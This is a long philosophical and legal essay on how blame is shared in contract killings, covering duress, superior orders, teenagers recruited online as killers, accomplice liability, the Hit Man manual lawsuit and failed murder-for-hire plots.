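*Duress* is the excuse that a person committed a crime because of a serious threat. Under the current rules in England and Wales, set out in the Law Commission's *Call for Evidence Homicide law* (2025), the threat must be of death or serious injury, immediately or almost immediately. Duress is then a complete defence to any crime except murder and attempted murder. Oddly, this makes it a defence to conspiracy to murder. If gangsters force a man to join a murder plot, he may be innocent if the police arrest him before he attempts the killing, but he is guilty of murder if he carries it out.

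The House of Lords held in *R v Howe* (1987), which also disapproved *Richards*, that duress is no defence to murder. According to e-lawresources' *R v Howe & Bannister*, Howe, 19, and Bannister, 20, were acting on the orders of a 35-year-old man called Murray. They kicked and punched a naked, sobbing 17-year-old after Murray threatened them with similar treatment, and another 19-year-old then strangled him. The next night Howe and Bannister strangled a second young man because Murray told them to. The Lords upheld their murder convictions and overruled an earlier decision that had allowed the defence to people who only helped with a murder.

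Lord Hailsham reasoned that an innocent person's life is worth at least as much as one's own or a loved one's, so someone who kills under threat can't claim to be choosing the lesser evil. Lord Mackay asked whether the law should ever give anyone the right to choose that one innocent person die instead of another. The Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen, quoted in CULS's *James Fitzjames Stephen on duress*, worried that if threats were a defence, criminals could "confer impunity upon their agents" by threatening them.

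Hailsham's and Mackay's arguments show that Dan has no right to kill Victor, but it doesn't follow that he is to blame for doing it. Someone with a *justification* has done nothing wrong, while someone with an *excuse* has done something wrong but doesn't deserve blame for it. If Dan had a justification, it would be hard to see what right Victor's bodyguard had to stop him, but Dan needs only an excuse to avoid blame.

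William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century jurist, wrote that a man under threat of death should die himself rather than kill an innocent person. Perhaps he should, but few of us can be sure we would, and it seems harsh to condemn someone for lacking courage we may lack ourselves. Blackstone's advice also doesn't help Dan, because if he refuses, his daughter will die rather than him.

In 2006 the Law Commission gave a similar reason for making duress a full defence to murder. It argued that the law should not stigmatise a killer if the jury accepts that an ordinary person of reasonable fortitude might have done the same. Its proposal would have required the defendant to prove the duress, partly because such stories are easy to invent. The lawyer Andrew Ashworth objected that nobody should risk conviction for failing to prove their innocence.

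Other critics opposed a full defence. Rogers argued that a person who intends a death decides that one innocent life is worth more than another, and has no right to make that decision. He preferred a conviction for second-degree murder, which would leave the judge free to choose the sentence. Wilson suggested a separate offence that would not label coerced killers murderers but would still record their responsibility for the death. This compromise is attractive, but it would still convict someone who did no worse than the jurors might have done in the same position.

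Stephen's worry is more about deterrence than blame, and it is weaker than it sounds. Excusing Dan would not let Carol go unpunished, since she would still be guilty of murder. Prison is also unlikely to deter a father who believes his daughter is about to die. Stephen thought that threats should reduce the punishment. But an English judge must pass a life sentence for murder and can adjust only the minimum term.

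The rule is especially harsh on children. In *R v Wilson*, a 13-year-old boy had been too frightened to disobey his father. According to a summary by the LCCSA (2007), a London solicitors' association, the Court of Appeal accepted that the law might be open to criticism, but held that duress was no defence to murder, however susceptible to it a defendant might be. In *R v Gotts* (1992), a father had ordered his 16-year-old son to kill the boy's mother, who survived. The House of Lords refused the defence for attempted murder too, but the boy was sentenced only to probation, which no judge could have given him if his mother had died.

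The law may change. The Law Commission plans to consult on defences in summer 2027 and publish its final report in 2028 (*Law of homicide*, 2026). It has proposed keeping the mandatory life sentence for people who kill intentionally, which would include Dan unless a new defence is created.

### Who looks forced?

People's judgments about whether someone was forced to act can depend on whether they are asked about the person who gave the order or the person who obeyed it. Young and Phillips (2011), in *The paradox of moral focus*, described a ship in a storm whose captain orders a sailor to throw cargo overboard in one version and passengers in another. They asked some participants "Did the captain force the sailor?" and others "Was the sailor forced?" The answers were similar when the sailor threw cargo, but when he threw passengers, participants were more willing to say that the captain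 forced the sailor than that the sailor was forced, although the first can't be true without the second.

The same thing happened with a story about a commander who orders his soldiers to torture captured rebels. The average rating was 5.54 for the claim that the commander forced the soldiers, and 4.53 for the claim that the soldiers were forced. Young and Phillips suggest that people focus on the person in the question and judge the amount of force in a way that supports blaming him. In another experiment, they always asked whether the captain forced the sailor, but varied which man the story focused on. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average answer was 5.11 when it focused on the captain and 3.96 when it focused on the sailor.

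Different people answered the two questions, so no one gave contradictory answers, and a rating of 4.53 hardly shows that respondents thought the soldiers were not forced. But the result suggests a risk that separate juries trying Carol and Dan would reach conflicting conclusions about the same pressure. One might find that she forced him to kill, and the other that he could easily have refused.

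### Soldiers and officials under orders

A soldier usually has reason to trust that his orders are lawful, so an order to shell a building may excuse him much as a convincing lie would. If his officers will shoot him for refusing, he has the excuse of duress. But an order that neither misleads nor frightens him is a poor excuse.

International law broadly follows this reasoning. The charter of the Nuremberg tribunal allowed judges to treat superior orders as a ground for a lighter sentence but not as a defence. The International Criminal Court's statute allows the defence only if the soldier had a legal duty to obey the order and did not know it was unlawful, and if the order was not manifestly unlawful. An order to shoot prisoners would be manifestly unlawful.

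Dražen Erdemović, who helped shoot hundreds of prisoners near Srebrenica in 1995, said his own side would have killed him if he had refused. In 1997 the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held, by three votes to two, that duress is not a complete defence for a soldier who kills innocent people. It later gave him five years in prison, a very short sentence for so many deaths.

Many people who give orders also receive them. Adolf Eichmann, who ran the office that organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps, presented himself as a minor official passing on other people's decisions. The Jerusalem court that convicted him in 1961 rejected this. The judges said that ordinary ideas about soliciting a crime were of little use when so many people had taken part at so many levels. They thought that closeness to the killing did not measure a person's responsibility, which generally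 increased from the man who "uses the fatal instrument with his own hands" up to the higher levels of command.

Senior officials tend to be more to blame than their subordinates because they decide more, are freer to refuse and bring about more deaths. Distance from the killing does not itself increase blame. A telephonist who puts a minister's call through to a camp is further from the killing than the camp's commandant, but far less responsible. Eichmann answered for many trainloads of victims, whereas a guard answers only for the people he helped to kill. Yet both may be fully to blame for the death of any one victim.

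Eichmann was also less remote than his common label, "desk murderer", suggests. He visited Auschwitz and Treblinka and knew what happened there. The historian Bettina Stangneth rejects the label because he took such an active interest in the killing.

### When the killers are interchangeable

In 1963 the German criminal lawyer Claus Roxin tried to explain how someone like Eichmann could be a perpetrator and not just an instigator. A person can commit a crime through somebody else, but usually only if the other person is ignorant or coerced, like Dan the nurse. Many of those who carried out the Nazi killings were neither ignorant nor coerced.

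Roxin argued that a leader can also control a killing through an organisation. The leader must have the power to give orders within the organisation, it must operate outside the law, and the people who carry out the orders must be interchangeable. If one of them refuses, another takes his place, so the leader doesn't need to control any particular killer. In 1994 Germany's Federal Court of Justice used similar reasoning to hold members of East Germany's National Defence Council guilty as perpetrators of killings at the border with West Germany.

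Hit men who say that someone else would have done the killing if they had refused are making a poor excuse. Roxin treats the killers' replaceability as a reason to hold the leader responsible, but he still holds the killers fully responsible.

Critics object that those people remain free. The man who fires could still refuse, even if someone else would replace him, so nobody else controls his decision. The replacement may also come too late, since a border guard who deliberately aims too high may let a refugee escape before anyone else can shoot. On this view, the leader either instigates the crime or commits it jointly with the guard.

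The objection is good if controlling a killing requires controlling the killer, but it makes little difference to how much blame the leader deserves. He intended the deaths and had every reason to expect them, which is enough on Blomberg's account, and German law makes an instigator liable to the same punishment as a perpetrator. Roxin's theory doesn't cover Carol, because she has no organisation and would have to look for another killer if Dan refused, but she is still fully to blame.

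### Teenagers recruited online

Some European gangs recruit teenagers online as interchangeable killers, a practice that Europol, the European Union's police agency, calls "violence as a service". ABC News' *Children are being recruited as criminals at an 'industrial scale'* (2026) describes recruiters who use gaming sites and messaging apps to find children as young as 13. In March 2025 a stranger shot dead a 16-year-old called Rio near a Stockholm gym. Swedish investigators said the gunman was another teenage boy recruited to kill, and told Rio's mother that her son had been in the wrong place at the wrong time.

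Sandford (2026), in *Adolescentes recrutados para matar*, reports that one network, Foxtrot, has links to about 35 killings in Europe. Europol's task force on violence-as-a-service had made nearly 200 arrests by December 2025, when Europol described the recruits as trained or coerced (iGuRu.gr, *Europol 200 συλλήψεις για violence-as-a-service*, 2025). By June 2026 it had made nearly 300 arrests across eleven countries, according to ABC News. The arrests include organisers as well as recruits, and some of those arrested may be innocent. The figures are good evidence that the practice is widespread, but they don't show how much choice the teenagers had.

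"Trained or coerced" could describe a boy who answers an advertisement because he wants money and status, or one whose recruiters have threatened his sister. The second boy has the same excuse as Dan when Carol threatens his daughter. The first boy's main excuse is his age. At 13 he probably knows that murder is wrong, but he may not grasp what it will mean for the victim's family or for the rest of his own life, and adults can easily flatter or frighten him. This makes him less to blame than an adult who kills for the same fee. A 17-year-old who has already killed twice has much less of an excuse.

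Criminal law treats age more crudely, with a fixed cutoff. English courts can convict a child as young as ten of murder. For decades Sweden exempted children under 15 from criminal responsibility, which gave gangs a reason to recruit them.

The recruits can be both perpetrators and victims, as ABC News describes them. Whoever recruited the boy who shot Rio wronged that boy, but Rio had done nothing to either of them. The boy's mistreatment reduces his blame only as far as it affected what he understood or how easily he could refuse.

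The recruits' youth does not reduce the blame of the adults who use them. The Brussels Times' *Europol arrests expose 'violence-as-a-service' networks in Spain, France, Morocco* (2026) reports the arrests of five suspected organisers and recruiters in August and September 2026. One is a man in his mid-twenties whom police suspect of instigating preparations for murder. Anyone who orders a killing is fully to blame for the death even when an adult carries it out. Sending a child also seriously wrongs the child, especially if the organiser chose him because he was cheap and would face a shorter sentence.

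Such an organiser resembles Roxin's leader, because he can message another boy if one backs out. But the boys belong to no organisation and he has no authority over them, so he has to persuade or threaten each one. That makes him more to blame than a leader who only signs an order.

### The professional

The hit man in the original story is an adult who knows the facts and would lose only the fee by refusing. He has none of these excuses, so he is as fully to blame for the death as Carol is.

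A professional hit man may have been recruited young. One of the suspects in the 2026 arrests was only 21, and today's recruits could later become professionals. Suppose a gang recruited Dan at fourteen and he is now thirty-five. His childhood may explain why killing comes easily to him, and the people who recruited him are still to blame for that. But his childhood excuses him less with every job he accepts as an adult, because he has had more time to see what he is doing and stop. If he can't leave without the gang killing his daughter, though, he is acting under threat again, however professional he looks.

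## How much blame falls on those who only help?

Carol and Dan had help killing Victor. Ben introduced them, and Sal sold Dan the gun. Each could have made the killing harder by refusing.

### Nine ways of sharing in a wrong

The medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas listed nine ways of sharing in another person's wrong. In *The Summa Theologica* (1947 translation), they are command, counsel, consent, flattery, receiving, participation, silence, not preventing and not denouncing. Flattery here means praising a thief for his courage, and receiving means sheltering him. In *Restitution*, a newer translation of the passage, receiving also covers giving him "assistance in some way or other".

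Aquinas held that anyone who helps to cause a theft owes the victim restitution. Those who order the theft, shelter the thief or take part always owe it, as do people whose consent the thief needed and officials who fail in a duty to prevent the theft. Advisers and flatterers owe it only if the theft probably resulted from what they said. People who keep quiet owe it only if their office requires them to speak up.

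Carol's part counts as command, although she has no authority over Dan and can only offer him money. Ben's part is closest to counsel, because he tells Carol whom to hire. His advice clearly contributed to the killing, so he would owe restitution. Sal's part counts as assistance to the killer. A neighbour who overheard them and did nothing would owe no restitution, unless she was a police officer.

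Aquinas also says that the person who gave the order must pay first, because the one who commands is the "chief mover". The person who carried it out pays next, followed by the others. This would put Carol first, Dan second, and Ben and Sal after them.

This is an order for paying a debt, not a ranking of blame. Once one person has fully compensated the victim, the others owe the victim nothing more, though the main wrongdoers must repay anyone who paid on their behalf. Aquinas treats the sin separately, as a matter for punishment. Nobody can give Victor back his life, but Aquinas says that people who can't restore what they took, such as a limb, should make up for it as far as they can, in money or honour. Victor's children might reasonably ask Carol to pay first without thinking that she was worse than Dan.

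The list also mixes help before a wrong with help after it. A review of Gregory Mellema's book *Complicity and Moral Accountability* objects that nobody can contribute to a wrong that is already over. Someone who hides Dan after the shooting is helping him to escape justice, which is a different wrong. The objection seems right unless the helper promised him the hiding place beforehand, because the promise might have encouraged him to shoot.

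The blame for staying silent is harder to judge. *Legal versus Moral Complicity* (Mellema, 2011) describes a murder in Michigan in which the killer's sister had known for months that he planned to hurt the victim. She also knew that her husband had driven him to the scene. She told nobody, but under American law her silence did not make her an accomplice. A court sentenced her to six months in jail for giving her brother a mobile phone three days after the murder, allegedly to help him avoid the police.

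Mellema thinks she could have been morally complicit even without the phone. He goes further than Aquinas, who imposes a duty to speak only on officials. Whether or not we call her silence complicity, a person who could save a life with a phone call and doesn't make it deserves a lot of blame. But unlike Ben and Sal, she has not made the killing any easier than it would have been if she had known nothing about it.

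### Putting numbers on help

In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), the doctor Chiara Lepora and the philosopher Robert Goodin propose a formula for how much blame a helper deserves. It applies only to people who contribute to someone else's wrong. In their short summary of the book, *On complicity and compromise* (2017), they call people who cooperate in a wrong "co-principals" and hold each of them fully responsible for it. Carol and Dan are co-principals because they have a shared plan and each does part of it. Ben and Sal are contributors, so long as they have not made the plan their own. A lookout or getaway driver who belongs to the gang would count as a co-principal, even though he never touches the gun.

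*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, an online guide to the book, gives the formula as:

Blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility depends on whether the helper acted voluntarily, knew he was contributing, and knew that the act he contributed to was wrong. A bank teller forced at gunpoint to open the vault has zero responsibility, and therefore zero blame. Badness is how bad the main wrong is. Shared purpose is how far the helper shares the wrongdoer's aim.

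A helper's contribution depends partly on how essential the help was, which Lepora and Goodin judge by imagining how else things might have gone. Someone who smuggles a rifle past security to an assassin may be essential to the murder, while a second assassin waiting in reserve is only potentially essential. The contribution also depends on how close the help was to the killing, whether the helper could have undone it, how often he helped, and whether he made the plan or went along with someone else's.

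To try the formula on Ben and Sal, we have to invent some numbers. Let the badness of murder be 80 and let shared purpose add at most 20, so that the worst possible helper scores 100. Both men acted freely and knew what was going on, so each gets 1 for responsibility. Ben's contribution is 0.6, because Carol had no idea how to find a hit man. Sal's is 0.5 because, although the gun was more directly involved in the killing, Dan could probably have bought one elsewhere. Suppose also that Ben gets a commission if Victor dies. That gives him some interest in the plan's success, so he scores 12 for shared purpose. Sal scores 0 because he keeps his money either way.

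| | Responsibility | Badness | Contribution | Shared purpose | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 1 | 80 | 0.6 | 12 | 60 |
| Sal | 1 | 80 | 0.5 | 0 | 40 |
| Sal, if nobody else would have sold Dan a gun | 1 | 80 | 0.9 | 0 | 72 |
| Sal, if he badly wants Victor dead | 1 | 80 | 0.5 | 20 | 60 |
| Sal, if he only half believes that the gun is for a murder | 0.5 | 80 | 0.5 | 0 | 20 |

We chose the inputs so that the first two results would match the levels of blame we made up for Ben and Sal when comparing shares with levels. If badness and shared purpose each counted for up to 50, the same facts about the two men would give Ben 60 and Sal 25. The formula doesn't determine how much each should count for, or how to combine the ingredients of contribution into one figure.

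The formula has problems that better numbers wouldn't solve. It adds shared purpose without multiplying it by the badness of the wrong, so on our scale an eager helper in a bicycle theft with a badness of 1 could score 20.5, slightly more than Sal does for selling a gun that he half believes is for a murder. A person who shares the killer's purpose but contributes nothing would score 20, although Lepora and Goodin don't count such a person as complicit.

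The third row has the same fault as Kaiserman's measure of contribution, since Sal's blame nearly doubles just because the other gun dealers in town are more honest than he is. That would be a reason to blame him more only if he knew that Dan had nowhere else to buy a gun.

Still, the formula is a useful list of things to ask about. Hugo Slim, a scholar of humanitarian ethics, calls the framework "a bit clunky" in his review of *On Complicity and Compromise*, but expects it to help people think through their choices. Under the formula, a helper can also be to blame without sharing the wrongdoer's aim, since the first half can be large even when shared purpose is zero. Lawyers have long argued about whether a helper must share that aim to be to blame.

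### The seller who doesn't care

Sal sells Dan a gun, knowing that Dan means to shoot somebody with it. Sal doesn't want anyone dead, and he would have been happy to sell the gun to a farmer instead. Is knowing enough to make him complicit in the murder, or must he also want it to happen?

English judges have generally been strict with such sellers. In *National Coal Board v Gamble* (1959), a weighbridge operator saw that a lorry was overloaded, but gave the driver his ticket when the driver said he would risk it. The court upheld the Coal Board's conviction for helping the driver to break the law. One judge compared the case to selling a gun for use in a murder, and said in a passage Kaiserman quotes that the seller "may be indifferent whether the third man lives or dies" and still be an accomplice. In *R v Jogee*, judges later ruled that an accomplice must intend to assist. That does not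 clearly protect Sal, because they also said that a person can intend to help by supplying a weapon without caring whether the buyer ever uses it.

American courts have disagreed about whether knowingly helping with a crime is enough to make someone an accomplice. In *United States v. Peoni* (1938), Judge Learned Hand held that an accomplice must take part in the crime as something he wishes to bring about. Peoni had sold counterfeit money to a man who resold it, and Hand did not think this made him an accomplice to the final buyer's crime. Two years later, in *Backun v. United States*, Judge John Parker wrote that a person who sold a gun knowing the buyer meant to commit murder would hardly escape conviction by showing that he had charged the full price.

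The Model Penal Code, an influential set of model criminal laws from the American Law Institute, follows Hand's view. Robinson and Darley (1995), in *Justice, Liability, and Blame*, report that the institute's members voted down a proposal to require only knowledge. In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court declined to say whether a gun shop owner would be guilty if he sold a gun to a criminal, knowing but not caring how it would be used.

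The best argument for requiring a shared aim is that almost everyone who deals with the public will sometimes help a criminal. A grocer sells Dan his breakfast, a landlord rents him a room and a mechanic services his car. If they have heard what Dan does for a living, a rule based on knowledge might oblige them all to turn him away. Kaiserman cites an Alabama case in which a court held that a man who brought a bootlegger his lunch was guilty of making the liquor, because the meal let the bootlegger keep working. It seems better to leave people free to do ordinary business without investigating their customers, as long as they don't join in the crime.

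A conviction also labels the person convicted. Calling Sal a murderer puts him in the same category as Carol, who wanted her brother dead. Someone who thinks murder is essentially an attack on a person's life could accept that Sal is greedy and callous but deny that he has attacked anyone.

However, Sal's purely financial motive is a poor defence, since Dan had the same motive. It would also be little comfort to Victor that Sal had nothing against him. Quality-of-will theories explain why Sal's indifference counts against him. He knew that Victor's life was at stake and gave it less weight than the profit on one gun.

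The worry about grocers and landlords also has less force here. Dan needs breakfast whether or not he kills anyone, and refusing to serve him would do little to protect Victor. Sal supplies the weapon for a particular killing that he knows about, and a seller can refuse to do that without investigating his customers. The law could require more than general knowledge of a customer's bad character without requiring that the seller share the customer's aim. In *People v. Lauria* (1967), a case about a telephone answering service used by prostitutes, a California court suggested that knowledge might be enough for a serious crime even if not for a minor one.

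*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* defines the broadest kind of complicity as contributing to a wrong when you know, or should know, that you are doing so. This definition includes some people who do nothing wrong. Lepora and Goodin's book opens with a soldier in a poor, war-torn country who asked Lepora whether he should use condoms when engaging in rape. She said yes, and later wondered whether this had made her complicit. Slim explains that, for Lepora and Goodin, being complicit is sometimes the best a person can do in a bad situation. A complicit person has a case to answer, but may have a good answer. Lepora could say that she was trying to limit the harm to the women, whereas Sal has no comparable defense.

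So Sal's knowledge is enough to make him partly to blame for Victor's death, and he would be more to blame if he wanted Victor dead. That doesn't settle what a court should convict him of. Some American states have a lesser crime of "criminal facilitation" for people who knowingly help, which seems to fit what Sal did.

Robinson and Darley tested whether ordinary people agree that a helper can be liable without sharing the offender's aim. They asked about 34 Americans to judge a man whose drunk friend wants to borrow his car and race home to change before work. The friend takes the car and kills two people outside the factory gate. Participants could choose no liability, liability without punishment (0), or a sentence from 1 (one day) to 11 (death), with 4 meaning six months and 5 a year.

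When the sober man willingly handed over the keys, sure that his friend would kill somebody, the average was 4.50. It fell to 3.56 if he was equally sure but first tried to talk his friend out of it. If he refused but left the keys where his friend might find them, it was 1.82, or less than two weeks in jail. The friend, who drove, averaged between 7.50 and 7.82 in every version.

The researchers conclude that people would punish helpers who don't share any criminal purpose. But individual answers varied a good deal around the averages. Even when the man handed over the keys after trying to dissuade his friend, 38 per cent wanted no punishment, and about two thirds wanted none when he left them lying around. Also, nobody in the story meant to kill anyone, whereas Sal's customer does. The study is good evidence that many people would punish a helper without a shared aim, but it doesn't show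 how many years they would give Sal.

### How people grade a helper

In another of Robinson and Darley's studies, an unhappily married woman decides to shoot her husband, whose death would make her rich, and a male friend who approves of her plan helps her to varying degrees. The participants, again about 34 people, rated both on the same scale, where 6 meant three years, 9 meant thirty years and 10 meant life. The table gives their average ratings for the versions in which the husband dies.

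| What the friend does | Friend | Wife |
|---|---|---|
| Realises that he would be willing to help | 0.00 | 10.15 |
| Sets off to give her his gun, but arrives too late | 1.15 | 10.15 |
| Agrees that she should go ahead | 4.15 | 9.59 |
| Warns her that her husband is about to leave town | 5.44 | 10.15 |
| Tells her where to buy a gun | 6.15 | 10.03 |
| Gives her his gun | 9.18 | 10.12 |
| Gives her a gun and teaches her to use it | 9.32 | 10.06 |
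| Gives her the plan for the murder | 9.18 | 9.97 |

The friend's sentence rises most when he hands over his own gun. He gets a little over three years for telling the wife where to buy one, and about thirty for giving her his. Further help makes hardly any difference. The man who plans the whole murder, whom the researchers call the mastermind, gets exactly the same average sentence as the man who only lends a gun, and both get less than the wife.

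Participants were lenient when the friend tried to help but failed. In that version he overhears the wife's plan and drives over with his pistol, but she has already bought a gun and shot her husband. Sixty-eight per cent thought he should not be guilty of anything. Under the Model Penal Code, he would be an accomplice to murder. On this point the participants were closer to Gardner, who thinks such a person has only tried to be an accomplice. But that alone wouldn't explain why they punished the attempt so lightly.

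The low rating for warning the wife is odd, because she would have missed her chance without the warning. The researchers expected participants to see it as unique and necessary help. Participants instead rated it as substantial help, about the same as lending the gun, but gave the friend who warned her a far shorter sentence than the person who lent the gun. They didn't excuse everyone who supplied only information, since they blamed the mastermind, who supplied only a plan. Perhaps some of them thought the friend was passing on news and not really taking part.

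These results suggest ranking Ben and Sal differently from how our invented numbers ranked them. Ben, who knows where to find a hit man, is rather like the friend who knows where to buy a gun. Sal is like the friend who provides one, to whom participants gave a prison sentence about ten times as long. But the friend approves of the murder in every version, while Sal doesn't care about it, so participants might have been much easier on a shopkeeper like Sal.

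The study is less informative about Carol and Dan, because nobody hires the wife. She wants her husband dead for her own reasons, stands to inherit and fires the gun, so she combines Carol's part with Dan's. Unsurprisingly, she was judged most harshly. The so-called mastermind is not much like Carol either. He is the husband's business partner and will escape a debt if the husband dies, but he pays the wife nothing, and only about half of the participants agreed that he had masterminded the crime.

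The study had too few participants for the exact averages to mean much. Each person also read all the versions, which may have encouraged them to look for differences, although the researchers told them they didn't have to give different answers. The broad pattern, that people judged the friend by how much he helped, is more convincing. Courts, by contrast, usually convict every accomplice of the same crime and consider any differences in their roles only at sentencing.

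In England, the mandatory life sentence for murder leaves little room for grading. Kaiserman cites an opinion that a person could be guilty of murder for saying "oh goody" on hearing of a plan to kill. He also cites a 2010 report on attitudes in England and Wales, in which nearly 80 per cent of people thought murder was an inappropriate charge for those who help or encourage a killing. A person could consistently give the friend thirty years for lending a gun and still not want to call him a murderer.

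### A manual for hit men

Sal meets his customer, but some helpers never do. In 1983 an American company called Paladin Press published *Hit Man*, a manual on contract killing written under the name Rex Feral. It sold about 13,000 copies. One buyer was James Perry of Detroit. Lawrence Horn later hired Perry to kill Horn's former wife and their disabled eight-year-old son. Horn hoped to inherit nearly two million dollars that the boy had received for medical injuries. In March 1993 Perry killed them both, along with the boy's nurse, at their house in Maryland. Many details of the killings matched the book's instructions.

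A jury convicted Perry in 1995 and sentenced him to death. Horn was tried in 1996 and received life in prison without parole. Maryland's highest court overturned Perry's convictions in 1999 because the trial judge had wrongly admitted a recording of a phone call. Perry was convicted again at a second trial in 2001 and received life without parole, the same sentence as Horn, who had paid him for the killing.

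The victims' families also sued Paladin, in *Rice v. Paladin*. The company wanted the courts to decide whether the constitutional right to free speech protected the book, whatever the company's intentions. For that purpose it conceded, among other things, that it had intended criminals to use the book to plan and carry out murders for hire, and that it had assisted Perry. The trial judge ruled for Paladin. In 1997 a federal appeals court reversed the decision, holding that the First Amendment did not prevent the families from suing over this kind of deliberate help. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. In 1999, shortly before trial, Paladin's insurers agreed to pay the families several million dollars, and the company stopped selling the book.

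No one at Paladin went to prison, but this was a civil case about compensation, and no criminal court ever considered the publisher's guilt. The lack of a prison sentence therefore doesn't show that Paladin was only slightly to blame. The agreed facts don't show what its staff really wanted, either. Paladin said that its readers also included novelists, police officers and people who enjoyed fantasising about crime.

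If the agreed facts are true, the publisher was in one way worse than Sal, because it meant its book to help people commit murder, while he doesn't care whether Dan uses the gun. It also offered that help to thousands of strangers, and Lepora and Goodin count how often someone contributes as one factor in blame. But it had never heard of Perry or his victims, and most copies probably led to nothing. A publisher that honestly expected only novelists and fantasists to buy the book might be reckless, but it would be much less to blame than a man who sells a gun to a customer he knows is on his way to kill someone.

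## How blameworthy is the planner if no one dies, or if the planner drops out?

Victor dies in most versions of the story so far. But many killings that are ordered never happen, often because the supposed hit man is a police officer or a swindler. Some instigators also change their minds after paying. To judge Carol in these cases, we need to know when she became blameworthy and for what.

### From the wish to the death

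Suppose Carol spends the winter wishing Victor dead. In February she decides to have him killed and works out how, without telling anyone. In March she hires Dan. In April Dan shoots at Victor, and Victor dies.

Carol's wish gives us little to blame her for. People can't choose which thoughts occur to them, and she might be horrified to catch herself imagining her brother's funeral. If she enjoys the thought and returns to it every night, that reflects badly on her, but she still hasn't done anything to Victor.

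Her decision in February is a new reason to blame her, because she is now set on his death. But she would only have to stop herself to prevent it. She may also be less committed than she thinks, since she might give up the plan if Victor offered to share the money or if the first hit man she met frightened her.

Hiring Dan adds much more, because Carol then acts on her decision, gives Dan a reason to kill Victor, and makes Victor's survival depend partly on what Dan does.

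Dan acts in April. Carol doesn't have to do anything then, so the only new thing to blame her for is failing to call him off when she could have. Once Dan has fired, the only thing left to settle is whether the bullet kills Victor. If Victor's death makes Carol more to blame, it does so even though she has done nothing more.

### Hiring a police officer

Asking or hiring another person to commit a crime is itself a crime, called *solicitation*. *§ 28.01 General Principles*, a chapter of an American textbook, explains that the crime is complete as soon as the request reaches the other person. So Carol is guilty even if Dan refuses. In England the maximum penalty for soliciting murder is life imprisonment, and the crime covers more than approaching the killer. In *Regina v Winter* (2007), the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of a man accused of asking someone to provide an alibi while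 a third person killed his wife.

A planner can be guilty even if nobody is in real danger, so police officers can pose as hit men. Yaffe (2014), in *Criminal Attempts*, discusses Ronald Decker, a Californian who made a down payment of 5,000 dollars to Wayne Holston, an undercover officer, to kill his sister. When Holston asked if he was sure, Decker said he was "absolutely, positively, 100 percent sure". The court held that the down payment was enough for attempted murder, which carried up to life in prison, while soliciting murder carried up to nine years.

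Yaffe thinks the court was right but couldn't explain why. He explains the ruling by arguing that forbidding something also forbids trying to do it. If a father tells his daughter not to jump on the sofa and stops her as she charges towards it, she can't object that he never told her not to try. The law of murder forbids bringing about a death, and Decker was asking Holston to bring one about. Yaffe would treat Decker's request as mere solicitation if the crime had consisted of an act by Holston rather than a result.

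Gardner's view of killing makes this harder to accept. If Holston had been a real hit man and had killed Decker's sister, Gardner would say that Decker had procured a killing, not that he had killed. It seems strange to convict Decker of attempting something he would not have done even if his plan had succeeded. But this affects only the name of his crime, since he did all he thought he needed to do to have his sister killed.

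Another worry is that an officer might talk a wavering planner into ordering a killing. In 1993 the Court of Appeal considered whether to admit evidence from undercover officers who had posed as hit men, in the cases summarised in LCCSA's *R v Smurthwaite : R v Gill* (1993). If an officer rings Carol three times in February and offers her a discount, we learn less about her from her agreement than we would if she had spent a month searching for a hit man. But she has still agreed to have her brother killed, and a real hit man might have pestered her in the same way. She isn't innocent, although the officer's conduct may be a good reason not to prosecute her.

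Some instigators say they never expected the plot to work. According to JC Post's *Prison* (2026), Asif Merchant paid $5,000 to undercover FBI agents he believed were hit men, in a plot to kill an American politician. He testified that he was playing along with an Iranian operative to protect his relatives, and that he expected the authorities to foil the plan. If that were true, he would not have intended a death, but he would still have been risking someone's life. The jury convicted him of murder for hire and attempted terrorism. The judge accepted that he had some concern for his family, but thought he was also "highly motivated to do harm to this country", and sentenced him to just over 27 years.

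### Paying a website

Swindlers sometimes sell killings they don't intend to carry out, since the buyers can hardly complain to the police. Kristy Felkins sent 12 bitcoin, then worth about 5,000 dollars, to a site called Besa Mafia to have her ex-husband killed. She corresponded with its administrator from February to May 2016 and told him where to find her ex-husband, according to *Nevada Woman Sentenced to 5 Years Prison for Hiring Hitman*, a press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of California. Law & Crime's *Ex-wife who paid bitcoin to hire a hitman from scam website* confirms that the site was a fraud.

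John Musbach paid such a site 20,000 dollars to have a 14-year-old killed so that the child could not testify against him. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) describes emails in which he scrambled to find more money and insisted that the killing go ahead. The administrator replied, "Unfortunately, our site is a scam", and demanded another 20,000 dollars to keep Musbach's name secret. Hackread's *Dark Web Hitman Paid with BTC to Murder Teen Victim* reports that Musbach later pleaded guilty.

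No hit man was going to attack these victims, but the customers didn't know that. A customer who strongly suspected fraud might be slightly less to blame, because she would think she was putting the victim at less risk. But it would be hard to believe that someone who kept sending money for months had strongly suspected fraud.

The table compares four instigators whose plans failed with one, Mario Fernandez Saldana, whose victim died. He arranged the murder of Jared Bridegan in Florida, and International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Manager Jared Bridegan's Murder Plotter Paid Alleged Gunman $10K* (2026) reports that the evidence against him includes 10,000 dollars in cheques. Among the failed plans, Business Observer covers DeAnna Stinson's, and ITV's *Factory worker tried to hire dark web hitman to kill ex-lover* (2023) and Planet Radio's *Norfolk woman who hired hitman to kill ex-colleague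 handed 12 year sentence* (2023) cover Helen Hewlett's.

| Instigator | Whom they paid | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Felkins | A fraudulent website | 5 years |
| Stinson | A website that took money but never arranged a killing | 6½ years |
| Hewlett | A website called Online Killers Market | 12½ years, of which 5 are on licence outside prison |
| Merchant | Undercover FBI agents | Just over 27 years |
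| Fernandez Saldana | The alleged gunman | Life |

The one successful instigator received the longest sentence. But the cases also differ in country, charge, target and plea, so we can't tell how much the death added to the sentence. Sentences vary widely even when the plan fails. *Texas prisoner gets 20-year sentence for soliciting officers' murder* (Rains, 2026) describes a prisoner who offered up to $50,000 to have several officers tortured and killed. His sentence was four times as long as Felkins's.

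### Moral luck

A fairer comparison is between two people who differ only in luck. Suppose Claire also wants her brother dead so that she will inherit. She and Carol go to the same pub on the same night, each with 20,000 pounds. Carol happens to sit next to Dan, and Claire next to an undercover officer. Victor dies, and Claire's brother survives.

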